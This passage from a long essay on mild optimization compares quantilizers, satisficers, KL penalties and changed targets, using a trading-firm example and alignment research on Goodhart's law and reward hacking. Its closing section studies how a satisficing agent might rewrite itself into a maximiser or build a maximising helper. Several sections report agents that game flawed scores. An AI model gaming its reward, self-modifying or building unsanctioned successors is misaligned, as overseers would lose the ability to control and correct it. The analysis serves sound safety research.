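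On this reading, the broad sense covers quantilizers and Kay's companies but excludes ordinary economising on search. It also covers some satisficers, though not one that has seen nothing better than the option it takes. This is a reasonable category. In each case, somebody has decided against taking the highest-scoring option because doing so would serve the goal badly.

But we can predict very little about what a procedure will do from the fact that it is oblique. Suppose the firm can rank plans by client service, use a satisficer, or use a 10% quantilizer. The satisficer goes through a list in random order, with all the projections already in view, and takes the first plan above $900,000. All three procedures can be oblique in the broad sense. Ranking by client service selects the harmful plan either every time or never, depending on how well that plan serves clients. With the original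 traders, the other two each select it about one time in 100. If the firm hires the safer traders, the quantilizer's chance falls to one in 100,000. The satisficer's chance stays the same because it goes through the same list and doesn't use the odds.

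## Whether a limit on optimization can be rewritten as a change of goal

A quantilizer ranks plans by projected profit, as a maximiser does, which is why it didn't seem oblique in the narrow sense. That argument assumes we can separate what a program aims at from how hard it selects. If every program with a limit on selection were really a maximiser with some other utility function, a designer who added a limit would be changing the program's goal.

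### Capping utility and capping its average

Some limits on optimization can be rewritten as a change of goal. The capped maximiser whose utility stops rising at $900,000 uses the same selection rule as an ordinary maximiser, but applies it to a different function, min(U, 900,000).

A threshold on *expected* utility behaves differently. Suppose an agent values any gamble at min(E[U], 9), so expected utility above 9 adds nothing. It is indifferent between a certain utility of 9 and a certain utility of 20. Now suppose a coin toss gives each amount on heads and 0 on tails. The toss for 9 has an expected utility of 4.5, and the agent values it at 4.5. The toss for 20 has an expected utility of 10, which the agent values at 9, so it prefers this toss even though it was indifferent between the certain amounts.

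No utility function over outcomes represents this agent, because an expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between a sure 9 and a sure 20 must also be indifferent between the tosses. If it maximises the expected value of u, indifference between the sure amounts means that u(9) = u(20), so ½u(9) + ½u(0) = ½u(20) + ½u(0). For example, a maximiser of min(U, 9) values both tosses at 4.5.

One could rewrite the limit as a goal by attaching utility to choices instead of outcomes, and assigning 1 to choosing any gamble with an expected utility of at least 9. This can be reasonable. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that a suitably formulated theory of maximising can allow for this. For example, a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake may like cake but dislike being the person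 who took the largest slice.

If a utility function can depend on any feature of a choice, every procedure maximises some utility function, because we can assign 1 to whatever the procedure does and 0 to everything else. Nobody could use that function to predict what the procedure would do with a new list of plans. Rewriting a limit as a change of goal is informative only if the new utility function depends only on outcomes and stays fixed while the procedure runs.

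### A price for departing from the base distribution

A designer could also charge the program for departing from what the traders would do. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence takes the ratio of each option's new probability to its old one, then averages the logarithms of those ratios using the new probabilities. The 10% quantilizer raises 100 plans from 0.1% to 1%, a ratio of ten, so its divergence from the traders is log 10, or about 2.3. Copying the traders has a divergence of zero, and always taking one plan has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the program ever picks a plan that no trader would propose, the divergence is infinite. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers who train language models on human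 feedback use a KL penalty to restrain the models.

Let γ be the base distribution and b the price per unit of divergence. The program chooses its probabilities π to maximise

Σ π(a) U(a) − b Σ π(a) log(π(a) / γ(a))

with the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra term that enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

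U(a) − b (log(π(a) / γ(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(a) equals log γ(a) + U(a)/b plus a constant, and therefore

π(a) = γ(a) × e^(U(a)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that nothing else does as well. If π* is this policy, the objective for any policy π equals b log Z − b D(π‖π*). The first term is fixed, and the divergence is zero only when π is π*. Cross and colleagues' optimizer in the railway example has the same form, with k = 1/b.

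Has the designer changed the target by adding the penalty? Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show how to fold it into the reward:

U′(a) = U(a) + b log γ(a) − b log π(a)

The middle term favours plans that the traders would often propose. It is fixed in advance, so adding it changes the goal. With that term alone, the program could still settle on a single action, as *When to use quantilization* points out. The last term spreads out the program's choices, and it depends on how often the program itself picks the plan. With b at $100,000, a plan that projects $900,000 is worth $900,000 if the program picks it as rarely as the traders do (0.1% of the time). If the program picks it 10% of the time, it is worth about $439,000, although the plan and its consequences are the same.

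U′ has the same value for every plan at the best policy. An ordinary maximiser given U′ as fixed at that policy would be indifferent between all plans, including the harmful one, so the penalty only partly translates into a new goal. Korbak and colleagues call the reward-maximising description "just a redescription" and prefer to describe the process as Bayesian inference, with the base distribution as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. They note that pure reward maximisation makes a language model's output repetitive, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising any reward work well.

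They also say that nobody would want a language model to produce only its single best text, even if the reward were perfect. That is a preference about the whole range of outputs, so for a language model the penalty may partly express what people want. The trading firm has no such preference and would be content to make the same excellent trade every day.

A designer could set a maximum divergence instead of a penalty on divergence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves, for one method of training on human preferences, that every limit has a matching penalty and vice versa. For that method, a limit can therefore be rewritten as a penalty in the objective, but the matching penalty depends on the pool.

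Suppose the firm limits the program's divergence to log 10, the same as the 10% quantilizer's. Putting a price of about $7.5 million on divergence instead would produce the same behavior. But the two designs behave very differently once the pool no longer contains the harmful plan. If the firm keeps the limit, the program makes about $963,000 on average, and the matching price falls to about $37,000. If the firm keeps the price at $7.5 million, the program barely departs from the traders and makes about $511,000.

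The KL limit is also a poor substitute for a quantilizer here. With the harmful plan in the pool, the program picks it about 43% of the time, compared with 1% for a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer never raises any plan's probability more than tenfold. The KL limit applies only to an average over plans, so the program can make one plan more than 400 times as likely if it changes the probabilities of the others very little.

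### An imaginary adversary

A quantilizer can also look like a maximiser that faces an opponent. In Carey's version, the program chooses its probabilities S, and then an adversary chooses the hidden damage, subject to a limit k on the average damage under the traders' odds. The adversary does best by putting all the damage on the plan whose probability the program has raised by the largest factor. The program can therefore guarantee itself no more than

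E_S[U] − k × (the largest value of S(a) / γ(a))

By Taylor's theorem, a q-quantilizer gets the most utility for any given largest ratio 1/q. That leaves only the choice of q. With the safer traders, k is $1,000 and the guarantee is still highest when q is about 4%.

A quantilizer therefore maximises a guarantee rather than an expected utility. The adversary chooses the damage after the program sets its probabilities, so the damage changes whenever those probabilities change. If the adversary had to choose first, the program could subtract the damage from each plan's profit and take the single best plan without randomising.

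*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximising reward with a KL penalty is also equivalent to a game against an opponent who alters the rewards. The worst-case cut to a plan's reward is b log(π(a)/γ(a)), the same adjustment that Korbak and colleagues include in the reward.

The two adversaries face different limits. Taylor's adversary can do any damage that averages k under the traders' odds, so with k at $1 million it can assign $1 billion of damage to the harmful plan, which the traders propose 0.1% of the time. The KL adversary must keep the average of e^(cut/b), under the same odds, at or below 1, so it can never cut that plan's reward by more than b log 1,000. With b at $7.5 million, this is about $52 million, a small fraction of the damage the plan actually does. This helps explain why the KL-limited program picks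 that plan so often.

The hypothetical adversary stands in for a designer who doesn't know where the hidden damage is and doesn't want to guess. A designer who was willing to guess could use a simpler method and change the target. If she thought that any plan projecting more than $10 million had a one-in-ten chance of doing $1 billion of damage, she could subtract the expected damage, $100 million, from its score. The harmful plan would then score −$50 million, and a maximiser would take the harmless plan worth $999,000.

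The same worry about hidden damage can therefore lead to either remedy. If we assign probabilities to the possible damage, we get a corrected target to maximise. If we instead guard against a range of possibilities, we may get a limit on selection, though not every range gives one. Suppose no plan could do more than $10 million of hidden damage, and hidden benefits had no upper limit. By Carey's theorems, the best guarantee would then come from either the top plan, which would yield at least $40 million, or pure imitation, and not from quantilizing.

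### A maximiser with a few bits

Another translation turns the limit into a restriction on output. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can single out one of 2^n items. On this account, a q-quantilizer does about as well, on its own utility function, as a perfect maximiser that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 10% and about 20 bits at q = one in a million.

The argument has two halves:

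- Draw a long list of plans from the base distribution and fix it. On average, one plan in every 1/q on the list belongs to the top q, so the first such plan probably appears early. Giving its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so a maximiser that can output a number of roughly that length can choose a plan at least as good.
- Suppose the base distribution gives any strategy that takes n bits to describe a probability of about 2^(−n). The best n-bit strategy then fills that share of the distribution by itself. A quantilizer with q set to the same share will choose that strategy or a better one.

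Some critics conclude that quantilization only restricts an AI system's output, which safety researchers had already considered and found inadequate.

The first half describes something very close to best-of-N sampling, since 3.3 bits are enough to choose one of ten plans drawn from the traders. If the translation is right, it counts against the idea that a quantilizer has a different aim, because the maximiser in the argument still ranks plans by projected profit but can't single out as many of them.

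The second half is weaker because it depends on the base distribution. "Copy yourself onto every computer you can reach" is a short instruction, so it would be fairly likely under a distribution that favours short descriptions. But a human trader would almost never act on it, so a quantilizer based on human traders would hardly ever choose it.

For the same reason, a small number of bits isn't reassuring by itself. One bit is enough to choose between two plans, even if one of them causes a crash. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers an explanation of why a policy can behave unusually and get a high proxy reward but a low real one, even when its KL divergence from an imitative base is only moderate.

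A reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* partly agrees with Jermyn that so few bits add little capability. It recommends quantilizers for tasks where the base distribution is already safe and a little selection is enough to succeed.

### Rules as filters, and unwritten rules

We can also try to translate in the other direction, from a change of aim to a limit. A rule against stealing removes thefts from the pool, and the agent can then pursue its own interests among the remaining options. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its designers can give every reply with a curse a probability of zero and keep the other replies in their original proportions:

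π(x) = γ(x) × f(x) / Z

Here f(x) is 1 for permitted replies, which contain no curses, and 0 for forbidden ones. A quantilizer also filters a base distribution and has the same form (ignoring ties), but its filter is based on profit, with f equal to 1 for plans in the top q and Z equal to q.

Some new aims don't work as filters. Ranking plans by client service puts them in a different order from ranking them by profit, and removing plans from a list can't reverse the order of those that stay. A profit maximiser would choose the plan that serves clients best only if every more profitable plan were removed, and somebody would have to rank plans by client service to know which ones to remove.

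The base distribution can also introduce unwritten rules. Carey allows a designer to leave a required behaviour out of the utility function only if the human demonstrations show it. Suppose the traders nearly always phone the firm's risk desk before a large sale. The call earns nothing, so a maximiser would skip it if that saved a dollar. If the traders skip it in one plan in 1,000, a 10% quantilizer skips it at most 1% of the time, even if nobody at the firm remembers what the call is for.

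This looks a lot like following a rule, but the program doesn't keep to the custom as someone committed to a rule would. If the traders skip the call in 1% of plans, and those plans are the most profitable, a 10% quantilizer skips it 10% of the time and a 1% quantilizer always skips it. Selecting for profit makes the program break a custom more often when breaking it is more profitable. The program also picks up the traders' bad habits, such as selling in a panic, the same way it picks up their customs. So quantilization seems to be only partly rule-following, and less so as q gets smaller.

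### Changing the conditions

Someone who only watched the program trade might not be able to choose between these descriptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behaviour doesn't split uniquely into a goal and a way of planning for it, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't fix this. For example, a program that wants profits and always picks the best trade for making them acts just like one that wants losses and always picks the worst trade for making them.

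Besides observing the program, engineers can change its inputs and run it again. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes interventions made before an agent selects its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't. The first kind is more useful here.

One test is to change the stated goal. If the engineers replace each plan's projected profit with the number of trades it involves, the maximiser takes the plan with the most trades, and the 10% quantilizer draws from the 10% of plans with the most trades. The program that ranks plans by client service is unaffected, because it never used projected profit. A similar test would work on Kay's companies. If building aeroplanes became less profitable than leasing them, a company that cared about building them would be slower to switch than one that only claimed to.

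The engineers run two other tests. In the first, they add 99 plans that no trader would ever propose, each with a projected profit of $60 million. In the second, they return to the original 1,000 plans and have the program score either a random 100 of them or all 1,000. The satisficer searches in random order and accepts any plan with a projected profit above $900,000.

| Program | Chance of taking one of the 99 added plans | Chance of the harmful plan, 100 plans scored | Chance of the harmful plan, 1,000 plans scored |
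|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Client-service maximiser | Depends on how they serve clients | 10% if the harmful plan serves clients best | 100% if the harmful plan serves clients best |
| Satisficer | 49.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% quantilizer | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Extra searching can increase the danger from the client-service program as much as from the profit maximiser, even though the two have different targets. It makes no difference to the satisficer and the quantilizer, which share the profit maximiser's target. A designer can therefore change the target and limit selection independently, which is good evidence that these are two remedies rather than two descriptions of one. The enlarged pool also distinguishes the satisficer from the quantilizer, because only the quantilizer uses the traders' odds.

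These tests can show whether a program is oblique in the narrow sense, which depends on what it responds to when it decides, but not whether it is oblique in the broad sense, which depends partly on why somebody adopted the procedure.

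## What each remedy protects against, and the evidence

A designer who can change the target and the selection rule independently can choose from four combinations. In this table, the goal is what the person or firm ultimately wants.

| | Takes the best option | Selects less hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks options by the goal | Moe, who cares only about price, takes the highest of his five offers | Simon's house seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000 |
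| Ranks options by something else | A university department publishes as many papers as it can | A 10% quantilizer draws from the traders' most profitable plans |

The trading firm wants profit without serious damage, so a program that ranks plans by projected profit belongs in the bottom row whether it maximizes or quantilizes.

Goodhart's law is a warning about the bottom-left cell, where an agent maximises a proxy. Obliquity in the narrow sense moves an agent from the top row to the bottom row, so an agent that still takes the best option ends up in that cell. Obliquity can therefore create the problem that mild optimization is supposed to contain. Suppose an airline finds that chasing profit drives customers away, so it tells its managers to maximise customer satisfaction scores instead. The managers can get excellent scores by refunding everybody who complains.

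Kay's successful companies mostly avoid this, probably because people seldom pursue a substitute goal as hard as they can. Boeing's engineers loved aeroplanes, but they presumably noticed when the company was short of money, which puts them in the bottom right. A program that ranks plans by client service takes nothing else into account unless somebody programs it to.

The two remedies can also work together. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the harmful plan ranks first for client service and a 99% chance that it ranks last, and that the ranking otherwise matches profit. If the program takes the top plan for client service, the firm loses about $8.5 million per decision on average. A 10% quantilizer that ranks plans by profit does about as badly. But a 10% quantilizer that ranks plans by client service picks the harmful plan only once in 10,000 decisions on average, and the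 firm makes about $854,000 per decision.

With the quantilizer, the firm can also be much less sure of its new target. It breaks even when the harmful plan has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking first, compared with 1 in 950 if the program always takes the top plan.

### Which remedy helps with which failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The table lists them alongside the failures that concerned Simon, Mill, Parfit and Kay.

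| Failure | Changing the target | Satisficing | Quantilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional Goodhart: the score is partly noise | Helps, by discounting noisy scores | No help | No help |
| Extremal Goodhart: the score stops tracking the goal at extreme values | Helps if the new target holds up there | Depends on the search order | Helps if the base distribution is safe |
| Causal Goodhart: raising the score doesn't bring about the goal | Helps if the new target does bring it about | No help | Helps somewhat |
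| Adversarial Goodhart: somebody games the score | Helps until they learn the new target | Depends on the search order | Helps unless they can influence the base distribution |
| Searching costs too much | Helps, because a rule or habit can replace the search | Helps | Little help |
| Attention spoils the goal | Helps | No help | No help |
| The goal is unclear | Helps if the agent revises its aims | No help | Helps somewhat |
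| Other people react to the agent's motives | Helps if the agent really has the new motive | No help | Helps somewhat |

The regressional variant is the mildest. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, an option with score s has an expected quality of

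s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variances, an option that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, and one that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. The winner's expected quality is lower than its score, but it is still the best choice, so a quantilizer or satisficer would lower the expected quality without any benefit. The remedy is to correct the target by discounting each score for its noise, which can change the ranking if some options are noisier than others.

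In the extremal variant, the score tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Gao and colleagues imagine a score that has learned to favour longer answers because they were better in its training data, even though answers stop improving beyond some length. Mild optimization works best against this variant, because the options a trusted source would often choose are rarely extreme. The trading program's harmful plan is an example, since projected profit is a good guide up to $999,000 but a very poor one at $50 million.

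Answer length can also illustrate the causal variant. Suppose well-informed writers tend to write longer answers, so length correlates with quality even though padding an answer doesn't improve it. A threshold on length doesn't protect against padding, since a padded answer passes. A quantilizer does better if it draws on answers that people wrote without trying to make them long, because most of the long ones will be informative.

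In the adversarial variant, a broker might learn how the program works and plant a fraudulent plan with an enormous projected profit. A maximiser would always choose that plan, but a quantilizer would never choose it if no trader would have proposed it. If the broker can persuade the traders to propose it 1% of the time, however, a 10% quantilizer will choose it 10% of the time. An AI system might also manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable of this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

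### Kay's reasons applied to machines

When paying attention to a goal makes it harder to achieve, only aiming at something else helps. Someone who satisfices by trying to be just happy enough at a concert still has to check whether he is happy enough. This reason for obliquity doesn't seem to apply to machines.

Simon argued for satisficing because searching for the best option takes time and effort, and that reason matters less as computing gets cheaper. But computers don't make the world predictable, and even a much better forecaster than Boeing's managers would have had trouble predicting the oil shock.

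The problem of other people's reactions carries over to programs, because customers and competitors can study a program's behaviour as they study a salesman's. Satisficing doesn't help. Even if the man stranded in the desert would settle for an adequate outcome for himself, keeping his money might be the first adequate option he thought of. A quantilizer does better if its base distribution comes from honest people. If they would break a promise to pay the driver one time in 100, a 10% quantilizer would break it at most one time in 10, though a driver might still not accept those odds.

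Kay's point that people discover their goals as they go applies to designers at least as much as to companies, since designers can't write down everything they want. But a program with a fixed score doesn't learn anything about its designers' goals by pursuing that score. A quantilizer can pick up some of what the designers left out from how its trusted source usually acts, though it won't learn more over time.

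*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason for restraint that is almost the opposite of Kay's. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to produce a catastrophe if it has a fixed objective that judges it only by outcomes. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score would rearrange the world.

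Kay recommends obliquity because people know too little to pursue their goals directly. Marklund and colleagues want to limit an agent's capabilities because it might pursue the wrong goal too well. Kay's case for indirectness should therefore weaken as an agent becomes more capable, while theirs gets stronger. Kay's advice to keep revising one's aims still applies, because their result concerns *fixed* objectives.

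### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then gives the robot the maximum reward. No agent can deal with this without some assumption about where the errors are, because the rewards it observes could also mean that the reward for showering is correct and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

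Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. Even then, agents that maximise reward can fail almost completely. A better agent visits every state, chooses one at random from those whose reward met a threshold, and stays there. They call this a quantilising agent, but it could equally be called a satisficer that picks at random, since it has a threshold and treats all states as equally likely.

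If at most m of n states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the best guarantee comes from a threshold of 1 − √(m/n). The agent's average loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is then at most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the loss is at most 0.06.

The experiment tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent did 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

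| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Random choice, threshold 0.2 | Random choice, threshold 0.5 | Random choice, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax did only slightly better. It makes better-looking actions more probable, as a KL penalty does when the base distribution treats all actions alike.

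An agent that picks evenly between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles should earn about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three grids, and the results for a threshold of 0.2 are close to this. All three thresholds allow the same tiles, because no tile is worth between 0.1 and 0.9. The poor results for the higher thresholds with one goal tile therefore presumably come from how those agents explored rather than from the rule.

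Individual runs also vary widely around the averages. Each agent settles on one tile, so some runs go almost perfectly and others are almost worthless. The grid suits random choice because its one corrupt tile has the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that random choice would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to give up a fifth of its score could probably have chosen from many ways of winning.

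### Three games

Carey tested quantilization on three games, giving the agents a flawed score in each:

- In Mountain Car, the player has to get a car from between two hills to the finish as quickly as possible. The flawed score was how far right the car was, and the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward. The flawed score was how far it leaned forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over.
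- In Video Pinball, Carey subtracted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The flawed score left out this penalty, and the maximiser trapped the ball.

The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human recordings and did better than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with imitating all the recordings, they did clearly better only in Hopper, and only at q = 1%, and they did somewhat worse in the other two games.

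This was not what the theory would suggest. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because only its hidden effects have an upper limit. Having so few Video Pinball recordings to learn from might explain some of the difference. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball, so the top 1% comes to about 38, 9 and 4. Even so, these tests are better evidence against maximising a bad score than for quantilizing it.

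### Selecting too hard with a reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for those preferences, and Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a system selects more strongly for high scores. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores.

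One method was best-of-N sampling, which has a KL divergence from the original model of log N − (N − 1)/N. That is about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They attribute the falling term mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart can't produce the fall by itself, because under their assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality.

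Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, where the gold score followed d × (α − β log d). Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier. At any given divergence, the penalised models had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty protects a model only by limiting how far it diverges, and doesn't improve its answers at a given divergence.

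Reinforcement learning also diverged much more than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit on divergence that is strict enough for one method may be too loose for another.

These experiments used GPT-3-family models, but the pattern has held with newer ones. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

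That is very slow growth. Taken literally, it means that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The formula fitted well for all three sizes of reward model, even when noise changed a third of the labels. (For the smallest, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.)

Their theory also helps with the choice of q. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then no selection method whose divergence is at most K can improve average quality by more than

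σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Selecting harder stops paying once K is near log(pM). A quantilizer has a divergence of log(1/q), so very roughly, a score trained on 1,000 relevant comparisons can support a choice of one answer in 1,000 but not one in a million.

Both sets of experiments use a model in place of people, so they can't measure the gap between people's judgements and what people really want. The researchers could also see from the gold score where the peak was, but a firm that had such a score could select by it directly. Another approach is to repair the target, and Aouad and colleagues mention earlier work in which combining several reward models, or scoring answers pessimistically, reduced the harm from selecting too hard.

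### Rare but enormous errors

The damage a bad score does depends partly on the size of its rarest errors. A quantity is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not *very* rare, as with personal wealth. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form that applies depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal.

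*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose that under the base distribution, the chance of an error bigger than t is 1/t². An error of a million points then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 adds ten points to its average score, but its divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.00015. The rest of the time it behaves as before, so the higher score reflects no real improvement. A 10% quantilizer can't do this, because it can raise the probability only tenfold.

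Quantilizers and satisficers are still vulnerable to rare scoring errors if they select too strictly. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, is mistakenly scored 100 points too high. Picking at random from the top-scoring 10% gives an average quality of 1.74. The top 1% gives 2.43, but the top 0.1% gives 0 because all of its scores are errors. The paper proves a similar result for an agent that accepts anything above a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to where it started.

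When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The researchers therefore examined the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that would get unusually high scores from one of the models. A language model that produced the best such string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results suggest that the two reward models are hard to exploit with little divergence, but they don't show this for other models. The researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality, and they think future rewards may have heavier tails.

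A bounded reward would prevent the problem. Suppose the trading firm caps projected profit at $900,000 and penalizes the program for diverging from the traders. The harmful plan now scores the same as 100 harmless ones, so the program picks it at most one time in 101, whatever the size of the penalty. With uncapped profit and a limit on divergence, the program picked it 43% of the time. Capping the *average* reward doesn't work, since a policy can reach the cap with a rare enormous error and copy the base distribution the rest of the time.

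Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* uses a similar idea to approximate quantilization in reinforcement learning. Kolb would replace the usual reward with one that levels off smoothly at a threshold. The proposal has no results yet, but it suggests how to combine a cap, which was unsafe by itself, with a base distribution.

### Results that people hardly ever produce

Some tasks require much better results than the trusted source normally achieves. For these, a quantilizer needs a very small q, even when the score is perfect. If quality follows a bell curve, Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that averaging three standard deviations above the source's mean requires a q of at most about 1 in 90. The limit falls to about 1 in 268,000 for five standard deviations and 1 in 66 million for six.

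The limit on expected harm rises by the same factor. If an engineer's plans cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, the six-standard-deviation quantilizer could cause one about once in 15 decisions.

Changing the target doesn't have this limit. Novelty search found routes through a maze that a direct search almost never found. But it had no safeguard against harmful behaviour, which didn't matter in a simulated maze. Marklund and colleagues see the same trade-off in objectives based on outcomes. A designer can reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but not knowing how also means the designer can't predict what the system will do.

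The designer could instead start with a more capable source, such as an advanced AI system, so a mild quantilizer would be enough. But unlike people, a new AI system has no long record of decisions from which to estimate its expected harm.

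## Whether each remedy lasts when the agent can change itself or build other agents

So far, the trading program has kept whatever decision rule the firm gave it. A more capable program might edit its own code, or write a second program and hand the work to it. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent following it would not replace it or build agents that lack it. An ordinary maximiser is close to reflectively stable, because a successor with another target, or one that tried less hard, would usually do worse by the maximiser's own ranking. If obliquity and mild optimization were one remedy, we would expect both to last or fail for similar reasons when an agent can change itself or build other agents.

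### An easy way to pass the threshold

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that we should assume a self-improving satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser. His example is an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine expected paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It could reach the threshold by working out a complicated plan. It could also turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser do the planning. In general,

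E(U, if the agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if the agent satisfices U)

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows one exception, for cases where others penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser. A commenter on his post suggests that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition. But a competent maximiser would also foresee the opposition, and would keep its demands modest for as long as that paid.

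The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser passes the threshold whenever staying a satisficer does, but not that the agent will choose to switch. Armstrong also argues that switching is easy for an agent that can already rewrite itself. Changing "take any plan above $900,000" to "take the top plan" is a very small edit. A satisficer's rule doesn't favour easy plans, but a search that starts with the simplest plans would find this one early.

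Suppose the firm's satisficer can also consider writing a profit maximiser and letting it trade. The maximiser would find the harmful plan, so this option has a projected profit of $50 million and brings the number of acceptable plans to 102. The program doesn't favour the new plan over the others, but with a random search order it picks it about 1% of the time. The change is permanent, since a profit maximiser has no reason to turn itself back into a satisficer. If the program makes one decision a day, there is a 91% chance that it will hand over to a maximiser within a 250-day year.

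The firm could ban the program from rewriting itself, but would also have to ban it from building anything similar. Another commenter mainly worries that a satisficer will build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper will carry on after the satisficer is satisfied. A different patch would require the agent, once it reached the threshold, to keep its expected utility above it. According to the discussion under Armstrong's post, this is flawed too, because the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off. Its expected utility can't fall if it never learns anything new.

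### The game show

Armstrong's general argument shows only that a satisficer *may* become a maximiser. A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which it has to. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. Sally knows that if she wins she will accept the 9, because 9 is enough. Before the toss, her expected result as a satisficer is therefore

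½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would refuse the 9 and wait for the 10, so its expected result is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second figure reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

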